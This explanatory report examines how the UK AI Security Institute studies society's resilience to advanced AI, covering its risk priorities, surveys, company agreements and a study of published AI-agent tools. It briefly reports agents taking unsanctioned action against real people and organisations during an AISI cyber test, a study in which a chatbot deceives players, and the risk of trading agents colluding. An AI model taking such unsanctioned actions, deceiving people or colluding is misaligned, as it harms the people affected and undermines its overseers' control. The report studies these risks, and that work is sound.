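# How government AI institutes measure societal resilience to advanced AI

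## What societal resilience means and which government bodies study it

Societal resilience to advanced AI is the ability of a society to absorb harm or disruption from AI, recover from it and adapt to it. Several governments have set up institutes to research frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The first, in the United Kingdom, at first mainly tested AI models, but it now also studies the society in which people use them.

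Suppose two countries get the same AI model, which is good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. In the first country, hospitals and banks install security fixes within days, keep offline copies of their records and can call on plenty of security specialists. In the second, hospitals run old software, few people know how to respond to an attack, and nobody keeps count of incidents. When criminals use the model against both countries, the first loses some working hours, while in the second, hospitals cancel operations and banks stop making payments. Because the model was the same in both countries, no test of the model alone could have predicted this difference. Similarly, a forged recording of a candidate released two days before an election does less damage where voters have a source they trust to check it.

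*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess whole countries. One of its four authors works at the UK institute. The paper concludes that a model with some ability to attack computer systems may be a lower priority for safeguards in a country with strong cyber defences. Where defences are weak, the developer might run different tests before release or set the model to refuse more requests.

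### How the parts of risk fit together

The vocabulary comes from research on floods, storms and other disasters. A United Nations expert group published agreed definitions for this field in 2016. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage, or social and economic disruption. The definition covers technological hazards such as dam failures and factory explosions, so it extends easily to the misuse or failure of an AI system. In the case of the two countries, the hazard is the attacks criminals carry out with the model.

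The United Nations defines exposure as the people, buildings and other assets located in hazard-prone areas. AI hazards don't have geographic boundaries the way floods do, so it makes more sense to count the people, tasks or systems a hazard could reach. For example, an attacker abroad can use a model against a hospital whose staff have never used AI.

Vulnerability refers to the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a community more susceptible to hazards. Old hospital software is one example. Coping capacity is the ability of people and organisations to manage a crisis with the skills and resources they already have. Gandhi and colleagues limit the term to the immediate aftermath of a shock, where it includes emergency services, incident response teams and stockpiles of medicine. Adaptive capacity consists of the policies and investments that reduce harm over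 the medium and long term, such as training more security specialists or setting standards for power and water companies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition, which Graveline and Germain reproduce in *Disaster Risk Resilience* (2022), also includes the ability to take advantage of opportunities. This matters for AI because defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

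These terms overlap. A shortage of security staff, for example, makes a country easier to hurt and also slows its response, so it could count as either vulnerability or a lack of coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They considered separating the two terms clearly by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided that this would be too hard to measure.

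Disaster researchers usually express risk as hazard multiplied by exposure multiplied by vulnerability. INFORM, an index that helps humanitarian organisations compare countries, merges hazard and exposure into one score and gives the lack of coping capacity a score of its own:

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

With invented scores, where 0 is best and 10 is worst, the two countries might look like this:

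| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and exposure | 6 | 6 |
| Vulnerability | 3 | 6 |
| Lack of coping capacity | 2 | 7 |
| Risk | 3.3 | 6.3 |

The same hazard produces almost twice the risk in the second country. Because the formula multiplies its parts, the risk is zero if any part is zero. INFORM gives the example of a cyclone, which poses no risk if it cannot occur, if nobody lives in its path, if the population is not vulnerable or if the country copes perfectly. Halving the lack of coping capacity lowers the risk by about a fifth, the same as halving the hazard score. A government can still improve its coping capacity when it cannot change what a foreign company's model is able to do.

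The equal weights are a choice, however, and other indices arrange the parts differently. The WorldRiskIndex, which covers 193 countries, treats coping capacity and adaptive capacity as components of vulnerability, according to the Daily Guardian's *PHL tops global disaster risk index for 17th year*. It does not multiply by a separate coping score. A country's position can therefore depend partly on how an index groups its components.

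### Why researchers dispute the word

The term "resilience" came to disaster research from other fields. Graveline and Germain trace it through the nineteenth-century engineer William Rankine, who used it to describe the strength and ductility of steel beams, to the ecologist C. S. Holling. In 1973 Holling applied it to an ecosystem's ability to absorb disturbance without changing its fundamental structure. Disaster researchers adopted the term in the same decade and have argued over it since.

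In *What Do We Mean by 'Community Resilience'?*, Patel, Rogers and colleagues (2017) reviewed 80 publications on disasters and found no common definition. Some researchers defined resilience as a continuing process of adaptation, some as an outcome in which the community keeps functioning stably, and others as a set of traits such as local skills, resources and leadership. The definition chosen affects how communities score. One questionnaire measures a community's potential to transform itself, while another gives weight to leadership, trust and attachment to place, and Patel and colleagues warn that identical communities could score very differently on the two. They suggest that studying the individual elements may be more productive than studying resilience as a single thing.

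The choice also determines when researchers can measure resilience. *Do we practice what we preach?*, by Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte, examines this for infrastructure such as power grids. Researchers who treat resilience as a process or an outcome have to wait for a disruption, and what they learn applies to that disruption. If a dike holds during a flood, the pumps behind it may never run, and the record of the flood won't show how well they work. A capacity exists all the time, but researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from a system's properties or from how the system behaves in many different disruptions.

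Halekotte and colleagues favour viewing resilience as a capacity, partly because a system can lose resilience while its performance stays the same. In their example, a storm destroys a spare power line without causing a blackout, but the grid is less able to withstand the next storm. Something similar could happen in a hospital if staff gradually forgot how to work without an AI tool, since patients would notice no change until the tool failed.

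The case for this view is strong for advanced AI, because governments have few past shocks to learn from and want to prepare before the next one. But nobody can measure resilience in this sense directly, so governments must rely on observable indicators, such as how quickly hospitals install security fixes. Halekotte and colleagues caution that combining such indicators gives a useful estimate but should not be treated as a precise measurement, because the right weights are usually difficult to establish.

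Definitions also differ on whether a resilient society returns to its old state or changes. Graveline and Germain compare the older idea to an elastic band that stretches and then returns to its original shape. They object that the society's original state may have included the weakness that made the disaster so bad. A hospital that restores the same software after an attack has recovered, but it is still vulnerable to the same attack. This concern led to the later phrases "build back better" and "bounce forward", which add learning and anticipation to the definition.

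The official wording moved in the same direction. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030*, which member states adopted in March 2015, defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, accommodate to and recover from a hazard. The UN's 2016 definition adds adapting and transforming, but still mentions preserving and restoring essential structures and functions.

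With AI, the tension is sharper for slow changes than for sudden ones. The United Nations separates sudden-onset disasters, such as earthquakes, from slow-onset ones, such as drought. A cyberattack is a sudden-onset event, with a working state to restore afterwards. Growing dependence on AI at work or in private life is closer to a slow-onset one, and by the time anyone measures it, people may no longer be able to return to the old state, or want to.

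### The UK institute and its turn to society

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes it as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety in the public interest. The institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and its first listed function was to develop and run model evaluations.

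A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one in which staff wrote requests for help with crimes, including hiding embezzlement from auditors, and reworded them to make a large collection. They put the requests to a variety of models, and a language model graded each answer as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantially helpful answers pointed to weak refusal training. The institute notes that these tests used only text and single requests, and measured only whether a model complied. No real company, auditor or police force takes part in such a test, so it cannot show how much embezzlement would result from the models' answers.

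According to the founding paper, evaluations may miss the full extent of a model's capabilities or fail to establish that safeguards work. The institute was not a regulator. Under the paper's terms, it would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions, which are choices about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards an AI system becomes available.

The government named "societal impacts" as one of four early priorities for evaluation, which included psychological effects, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and trust in institutions. It expected some of this work to happen after release, using usage data and incident reports. But the work still started from the AI system and the harm it might do, and the founding paper contained little about how well banks or hospitals would withstand that harm.

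On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) called the change a "reset". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quoted the government as saying that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This change dropped part of the 2023 list.

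In its May 2025 agenda, the institute listed societal resilience among its risk domains and called it "a new research activity for 2025", although those announcements might have led readers to expect less research on society. The institute said it was starting this work because it was unclear how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast adoption would go, and how resilient UK society was to AI's spread.

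The AI Security Institute uses the term "societal resilience" more loosely than disaster researchers do. In its agenda, the heading covers risks that emerge as frontier AI spreads and interacts with economic and social structures, which disaster researchers would mostly call hazard and exposure. On its website, the institute asks how to make society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI, which is a question about coping and adaptive capacity. Evidence about hazard and exposure does not answer that question. For example, a survey could show that half of all hospitals use an AI tool, but not whether any of them could manage a week without it.

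The institute has the means to pursue both. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before their public release. It also works with a network of similar institutes abroad, whose interest in societal resilience varies.

Three questions arise about each of these bodies: what it measures, why it chose those subjects over others, and what people can use its results for. The subjects might include reliance on AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps), emotional dependence, beliefs, work or the capacity of institutions. The last question includes, in particular, whether an institute's evidence about a society can inform the decision to release a model when the institute does not make that decision.

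## How the UK institute chooses risks and gathers evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot study every way AI might harm society. *Navigating the uncharted*, which AISI published in July 2025, explains how its Societal Resilience Team chooses which risks to study. The team gives priority to risks that current or near-term frontier AI enables and that could cause serious harm. It focuses on harms it believes it can track, monitor and mitigate.

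The AI Security Institute as a whole uses somewhat different criteria. In its May 2025 agenda, it looked for severe and widespread harm or threats to national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and solutions that a government-backed research body can best deliver. The Societal Resilience Team added ease of tracking as a condition for its own work.

### How the criteria led to four priorities

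The requirement about current or near-term AI rules out harms that depend on systems many years away. AI does not have to be the only cause. Fraud, for example, existed long before chatbots, but AI helps criminals write more convincing scams and reach more victims. Serious harm can come from one large event, such as the failure of a power grid, or from thousands of smaller losses. A risk is feasible to study only if there is a source of data and somebody who could act on the results.

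The team started with four priorities: critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial system instability.

Critical overreliance means depending on AI for important decisions, such as those in running energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks, so heavily that a fault could cause accidents or widespread failures. In guidance for grant applicants, AISI warned that users may act on incorrect outputs or be unprepared when an AI system suddenly becomes unavailable. A grid operator could avoid the first problem but not the second if its staff caught errors by checking every AI forecast but couldn't make a forecast themselves.

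The team's work on emotional dependence covers AI systems with human-like features, including companion apps. The team worries that users, especially young and vulnerable people, could form unhealthy attachments or become easier to manipulate. Under fraud and crime, it studies scams and financial fraud that AI makes faster, larger in scale and more convincing.

AI agents could destabilise the financial system if many of them make connected decisions in the same markets. For example, if hundreds of trading agents treat the same price fall as a signal to sell, their sales would push the price down further and trigger more sales. AISI warned that such interactions could lead to crashes or liquidity crises, in which firms can't raise cash when they need it.

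When the team chose these priorities, criminals were already using AI for fraud, and chatbots had already influenced some young people towards self-harm. By contrast, the team described failures of interacting agents and of AI in critical infrastructure as "just coming into view". It did not publish scores for the risks it considered, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed existing harms against larger ones that might never happen.

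### What moved down the list

Two months earlier, the research agenda had listed six large-scale risks for the team to model. Their positions changed as follows.

| Risk in the May 2025 agenda | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Widespread overreliance on AI | Priority, with a focus on critical decisions |
| AI embedded in the core systems of critical national infrastructure | Part of critical overreliance |
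| Instability in markets or communications from interacting AI agents | Priority for the financial system |
| Harm to health or security from unreliable outputs | No separate priority; use in healthcare to be monitored |
| Threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market | To be monitored |
| Mass dissemination of AI-generated content | To be monitored, as part of the "information ecosystem" |

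The team also planned to monitor how people use AI in education and justice. Emotional dependence and fraud were not among the six risks in May because the agenda had assigned them to other research areas, Human Influence and Criminal Misuse. By July, AISI was publishing its work on criminal misuse under the heading of societal resilience.

AISI did not explain each change, but the feasibility criterion probably accounts for some of them. A scam has a victim, a date and a sum of money, but employment also responds to interest rates, trade and taxes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of AI. Similarly, the team left "more diffuse" economic effects out of its later results because AISI concentrates on impacts closely tied to what the models can do.

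The institute still studied subjects that it ranked lower. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of AI and worker productivity, which it ran with the government's new Future of Work Unit. AISI's Human Influence team continued to study political persuasion.

### Four steps of work

Once it has chosen a risk, the Societal Resilience Team works in four steps: it maps how people use AI, measures vulnerability and impact, builds monitoring systems and tests solutions. A hypothetical case involving banks shows how the steps fit together.

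To map use, researchers would find out which banks let AI agents approve payments, for which customers and up to what amount. They would also look for unapproved uses, such as an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot. To measure vulnerability and impact, they would ask which banks could still make payments if the agents stopped, and whether a failure at one bank would spread to others.

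A monitoring system would repeat a few of these measurements, perhaps every three months, so the government could see whether dependence was growing. Finally, the researchers would test solutions. They might ask some banks to practise manual payments every month, then switch off the agents in an exercise and compare how quickly those banks and others recovered.

In disaster research terms, mapping use mostly measures exposure, while the recovery exercise comes closest to measuring coping capacity. The exercise is much harder to arrange because banks would have to take part and accept some disruption, whereas a researcher can often map use without asking anyone's permission.

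### The division of labour with the Human Influence team

Societal resilience research at the AI Security Institute (AISI) overlaps with the work of a separate Human Influence team. AISI says this team mainly runs laboratory studies of how AI affects individuals. It examines deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems, and influence that users don't notice. The Societal Resilience team studies what happens as AI spreads through businesses, communities and critical sectors.

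One Human Influence experiment is a game in which one player, the detective, chats with another, the target, and tries to work out the target's gender. The researchers tell the target either to be honest or to deceive the detective. People play both roles, and so does a chatbot that AISI designed to be as human-like as possible. Over repeated rounds, the researchers can measure how well the chatbot reads intentions and misleads people, and whether some groups are easier to deceive. Participants face no real harm because they can only lose a point in the game.

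This shows what a chatbot can do to a person in controlled conditions, but not how many people encounter deceptive chatbots in ordinary life or how much money they lose to them. The Societal Resilience Team collects the kind of data needed to answer those questions.

The boundary between Human Influence and societal resilience is least clear for emotional dependence. The May 2025 agenda placed emotional bonds with AI under Human Influence, but two months later emotional dependence became a societal resilience priority. In a 2026 job advert, AISI still tasked the Human Influence team with identifying risks to users' agency and wellbeing.

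### Where the data come from

The Societal Resilience Team intended from the start to use large datasets. AISI's April 2025 job advert, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, mentioned consumer usage data, measurements of adoption and monitoring of AI incidents. The research agenda added interviews, case studies and observation in places where people use AI.

AISI published many of its results on society in December 2025 in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends in advanced AI. The report draws on two years of research into more than 30 AI systems. Most of the report concerns what models can do and how well their safeguards work. One of its seven numbered sections covers societal impacts, with political information and persuasion, emotional dependence, and critical infrastructure as its subjects. Fraud is not one of the section's three subjects,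 although it was one of the team's four priorities.

AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters about political information and a separate, census-representative sample of 2,028 people about emotional uses of AI. Surveys can reach people who never write about AI online, but respondents may forget how often they use a chatbot or be embarrassed to admit it.

AISI also gathered public material from the internet, a method known as scraping. It analysed posts in a Reddit community about AI companions and listings of tools that developers had published for AI agents. Scraping records what people do without relying on their memory, and researchers can repeat it cheaply. But people who post about companions may be more attached to them than other users, and a published tool may have no users. AISI acknowledged that it had looked only at public tool listings and had not checked the publishers' claims about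 their tools.

Randomised controlled trials are better at showing whether AI use causes an effect. Researchers randomly assign participants to use an AI system or to do something else, such as search the internet, and then compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. However, the researchers choose the task and how long it lasts, and a trial of a few weeks can't establish what years of use would do.

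The institute studies crime using threat modelling, in which it sets out the steps an offender might take to cause harm and identifies where AI would help. It then tests models on those steps. In early 2026, it published a method for measuring how much text-based models could assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Like the institute's embezzlement test, the method cannot measure how many offences would follow.

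None of the societal findings in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came from interviews or field observation, which is a significant gap for some questions. To learn whether a hospital could work without its AI tools, for example, researchers would probably have to visit it, talk to the staff and watch an exercise.

AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report, which would show trends if AISI asked the same questions each time. It had not announced a second edition on its blog by 26 October 2026. The first edition combined results without naming models or companies, and AISI said readers should not treat it as a forecast.

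### What the agreements with companies provide

AI companies hold usage data, or records of what people do with a released system, which can provide evidence that surveys and scraping cannot. These records could show which tasks users hand over, how long they talk to a chatbot and whether their habits change. In its 2025 agenda, AISI planned to work with developers and law enforcement on usage data to understand what criminals ask AI systems to do. It has since announced agreements with three companies, which include research on society, but none of the published terms or announcements contains an explicit promise to provide usage data.

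The agreement with Google DeepMind is the most detailed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) for the government. Under it, the company will give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models, and the two sides will do joint research on societal resilience and share technical information about real-world impacts, including economic effects. The agreement lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. Neither side may process personal data for the other without a separate data-sharing agreement.

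Isaac and Larter (2025) promised access to "proprietary models, data and ideas" in DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. The institute's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, also mentioned shared data. Neither specified which data. The word could mean records of conversations or, just as easily, test results.

The planned research does not clearly depend on usage data either. To study economic effects, DeepMind and AISI will simulate work tasks, have experts score and validate them, and sort them by features such as complexity. They hope this will help predict long-term effects on the labour market. Isaac and Larter also described joint work on AI that follows instructions correctly but behaves in ways that conflict with a user's wellbeing. AISI did not include that subject in its own list of initial research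 areas.

The same memorandum covers the use of DeepMind's products in public services, including a possible "Gemini for Government" offer. AISI is part of the department that signed it, so the department is encouraging the use of a company's AI while the department's own researchers study the risks of depending on AI. The memorandum rules out any advantage for the company in government procurement, which protects competing suppliers but leaves unclear how free the researchers would be to publish an unwelcome finding.

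The voice AI company ElevenLabs made a three-year agreement with the UK government in February 2026. ElevenLabs is providing its voice models for large, controlled experiments on whether people can tell an AI from a human in live conversation. The researchers will also test whether people behave differently, or disclose different information, depending on which they think they are talking to. AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* presents this as research on trust, but the results would also help explain how telephone scams succeed. The published terms cover access to models but do not mention records of the calls that ElevenLabs' customers already handle with AI.

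Microsoft followed in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research on how chatbots interact with users "in sensitive contexts". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* uses almost the same words. Neither organisation explained which contexts it meant, though conversations about mental health seem an obvious candidate.

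Model access lets AISI run experiments in which it varies how a system behaves and measures how people respond. It does not show how customers use the system at home or at work. The companies may share usage records privately, but they have made no public commitment that outside researchers can rely on.

### The grants for outside research

AISI also funds other researchers to study society. In October 2024, before it set up the Societal Resilience Team, it opened a grants programme for "systemic AI safety". According to AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, this research includes studying how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to AI-assisted cyberattacks and how to reduce that vulnerability.

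The programme received more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers shortlisted 82 of them, an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the institute made the final choice. In April 2025, AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 winners, each with a grant of up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million.

The projects vary. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute received funding to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and ways to reduce the risk of public disorder. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing processes for investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them. His project is directly relevant to adaptive capacity, since a country that investigates failures can prevent some future ones.

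Adel Bibi's project at the University of Oxford is closer to testing AI systems. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, his group is developing ways to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate computers, for example to send emails or make bank transactions. Safer agents would reduce the hazard, but the project would not show how well a bank copes when an agent fails.

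AISI chose these projects before it published its four priorities, and the projects cover a wider range of topics, including privacy risks from wearable devices, the effects of automation on operators' skills, and AI in judicial decisions. The institute expected findings within 12 months of the April 2025 announcement. By late October 2026 it had not published a summary of the results on its blog, although individual teams may have published their own.

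A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and supports research on the team's priorities as well as other AI security questions. It offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. AISI normally pays after it has approved a final evaluation report, though it may agree to some payments at earlier milestones. A large university can cover its costs until it is paid more easily than a small charity that works with people harmed by AI.

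### What the feasibility criterion favours

AISI has good reasons to prefer risks that researchers can track. It can repeat a measurement after a company changes its product or the government changes a rule, and so learn whether the change helped. Other researchers can also check the result. A team that concentrated on risks with no available evidence could offer ministers little more than opinion.

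But the criterion can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to count. The team worries about overreliance in energy grids and telecommunications, yet the critical infrastructure part of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* relies on easily collected public listings of financial tools. Public registries don't include a grid operator's internal forecasting system or an agent that a bank has built for itself. The number of public tools could rise sharply even if banks ignored them, and it might not change if banks handed major decisions to private systems.

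The criterion seems to have influenced the evidence AISI gathered more than the priorities it chose. If AISI had applied it strictly, it might have left out critical overreliance, because infrastructure failures are rare and provide few observations. AISI included it anyway, presumably because the possible harm is so large, but had to use whatever data was available.

A government can also reduce a shortage of data. Regulators could require banks to report which decisions they give to AI, or hospitals to record how long they can work without it. A legal duty to report could help AISI track risks that are hard to follow under voluntary arrangements.

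### Priorities and structure in 2026

By 26 October 2026, AISI had not announced a replacement for the four priorities on its blog. Its job adverts are weak evidence of some change. AISI's *Research Engineer* advert, which had a June 2026 deadline, was for a "Societal Impacts" team that studied crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). The advert did not mention critical overreliance or financial instability.

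AISI had already used this team name and almost the same list in February 2025, before it published its societal resilience priorities. In December 2025, AISI's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* still called the team Societal Resilience. The 2026 advert also listed analysing publicly available AI agents as a possible project, so work related to overreliance may have continued under a different label. AISI's *Research Assistant*, another advert with a June 2026 deadline, shows that Human Influence was still recruiting under its own name.

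The institute's public output indicates more clearly where its attention went. On 8 June 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. None of the 18 blog posts that followed, up to 26 October, was mainly about overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud or financial stability. They were mostly about cyber capabilities, biological models, evaluation methods and AI agents' behaviour. Two were about an incident in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own cyber tests. Blog posts don't cover all of the institute's work, and it keeps some research confidential, but the public evidence about AI's effects on society grew little in those months.

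Adam Beaumont was the institute's director in December 2025. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

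Meanwhile, the government began to use "resilience" mainly to mean defence against cyberattacks and failures of AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) reported that two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. This work concerns coping capacity more directly than most of the institute's published research on society.

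The government will also examine how organisations could identify and report near misses, in which an AI system almost causes serious harm, but it has not settled the details. If hospital and utility operators had to report near misses, AISI could study critical overreliance through failures inside those organisations, which public tool listings do not record.

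## Tracking which tasks are handed to AI agents

Companies rarely announce when they let an AI agent send invoices or edit a database. The tools that agents use are easier to observe because many developers publish them online. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at AISI and the University of Oxford. The study is relevant to two of AISI's four priorities, critical overreliance and financial instability.

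A language model on its own only produces text, so it can draft a payment instruction but needs a tool to send it. Stein calls everything an agent can do with its tools its "action space" and treats this as a source of risk separate from the model's abilities. For example, an agent can wipe a company's database by mistake only if it has a tool that can delete records.

### How the study found the tools

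The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software and data. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools in a format any compatible agent can use. A calendar server might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them.

Public servers can be an early sign of what agents will soon do more widely. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added calendar tools to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

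Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from the Smithery registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and projects without stars. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the documentation of the rest and discarded any that were not a working type of server or had no clearly described tools. The model then listed the tools on each of the 19,388 remaining servers.

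The study therefore relies on what developers wrote about their tools. Stein read each server's documentation only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. If a server created in January 2025 gained a payment tool that August, the data would show the tool as dating from January, so some early counts may be too high.

### How the study sorted them

Claude sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools gather information, for example by searching the internet or reading a bank balance. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning programs, process information. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or the course of a drone. Claude also labelled each server as narrow-purpose if it works in a limited setting, such as one company's payment service, or general-purpose if it lets an agent control a web browser or run any code.

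To find out what kind of work each tool supports, Stein used Claude to match it to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET contains 18,796 descriptions of tasks, each of which belongs to an occupation. That is too many for a language model to process at once, so Claude narrowed them down in three steps. It picked one of 12 broad domains, then one of about 33 clusters of tasks within that domain, and finally one of about 47 tasks within the cluster.

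The occupation also determines the stakes. In an O\*NET survey, workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances, and each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100 based on their answers. Stein counted scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. This method is rough because a tool receives the score of the whole occupation. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, though doctors do both.

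To check the labels, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers.

| Label | Agreement with Claude | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.70 |
| Broad O\*NET domain of a tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Broad O\*NET domain of a server | 78% | 0.32 |
| General-purpose or narrow-purpose | 72% | 0.30 |
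| Degree of payment autonomy | 83% | 0.42 |

Fleiss' kappa shows how far the human labellers agreed with one another beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters here because about two-thirds of the servers are for software work, so two people who labelled servers at random in those proportions would agree about half the time.

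The division into perception, reasoning and action is the most reliable. The stakes ratings are less reliable because they depend on the most specific O\*NET labels, on which Claude and another model, GPT-5, agreed less than 70% of the time. Stein therefore mostly reports the 12 broad domains.

### What the tools do

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only about 5% of downloads. The download figures come from NPM and PyPI, two services that developers use to install software, and cover 3,854 of the servers. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

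Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, they grew from 21% to 71%. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The UK AI Security Institute's blog post about the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24% rather than 27%.

Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, because NPM and PyPI record installations but not which tools an agent then calls. For example, each installation of a browser server with two tools for reading pages and eight for clicking and typing adds eight uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads. The 65% is therefore better understood as a measure of what people equip their agents to do.

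On NPM, the 13 most popular servers account for 79% of downloads, so mislabeling one of them could noticeably change the result. Among all published tools, regardless of downloads, only 36% are action tools.

Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, but finance is the exception. Stein plotted the number of action tools for each occupation against its stakes and fitted a curve. Accountants, financial managers and financial services agents had more tools than the curve predicted. However, the curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so many are far from it. The growth in payment tools is stronger evidence that finance deserves attention.

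### Following one payment tool

Stein counted 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The blog post gives 46 and "over 1,200", but its count stops in January 2026. Average growth was about 31% a month in both counts. Another month at that rate would take 1,200 to roughly 1,570, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the final counts. The one-server difference between the starting counts probably reflects a small revision to the data.

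Claude rated these servers for payment autonomy on a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: the server has no payment function.
- 1: an agent can view information about payments.
- 2: an agent can create a payment request or link.
- 3: an agent can pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal.
- 4: an agent can pay directly.

Stein describes the 1,578 servers as able to make payments, but that number comes from a chart that counts servers with "any tools for payments". Some of these servers may only create payment links or show past transactions.

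One tool that can clearly move money is "send_transaction", on the base-mcp server, which connects agents to the blockchain network Base. Stein published the server's payment rating as a worked example but not its occupational labels, so the O\*NET steps below are the likely ones.

| Step | Result for "send_transaction" |
|---|---|
| List the server's tools | One of six, alongside tools that check a balance and estimate fees |
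| Perception, reasoning or action | Action, because it transfers cryptocurrency |
| General-purpose or narrow-purpose | Narrow-purpose, because the server works only on Base |
| O\*NET domain | Probably business management, finance and customer service |
| Stakes | Probably high, if Claude matched it to an occupation such as financial manager |
| Payment autonomy | 4 out of 4 |

The server received the top rating because the agent already has the private key, a secret code that authorises payments from a digital wallet, and can use it without anyone's approval. No bank or payment company processes the payments, so there may be no one who can stop or reverse a mistaken one.

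### Why a central bank wants this information

Central banks oversee money, payments and financial stability, so software that makes payments by itself concerns them directly. Denton (2025) made this argument in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog.

AI agents could make bank runs faster. Suppose thousands of a bank's customers have agents managing their savings, and a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. Many of the agents run on the same few language models, so they interpret the rumour in the same way and move the deposits within seconds. Every agent has done what its owner wanted, but the bank runs out of cash. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, raised this kind of problem in November 2026. It warned that agents could speed up movements of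 deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even when each system works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Trading is another concern. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He also thought they could threaten liquidity, which traders need to buy and sell easily.

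The Bank already surveys financial firms about AI with the Financial Conduct Authority, but only every two years. New uses of AI show up sooner in public tools. A wallet tool for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, was on GitHub in January 2025, an official version followed in April, and the company announced its agent wallet in mid-2025. Surveys had not yet picked up such wallets when Stein wrote the paper. Tool counts also include developers outside the regulated firms that the Bank surveys.

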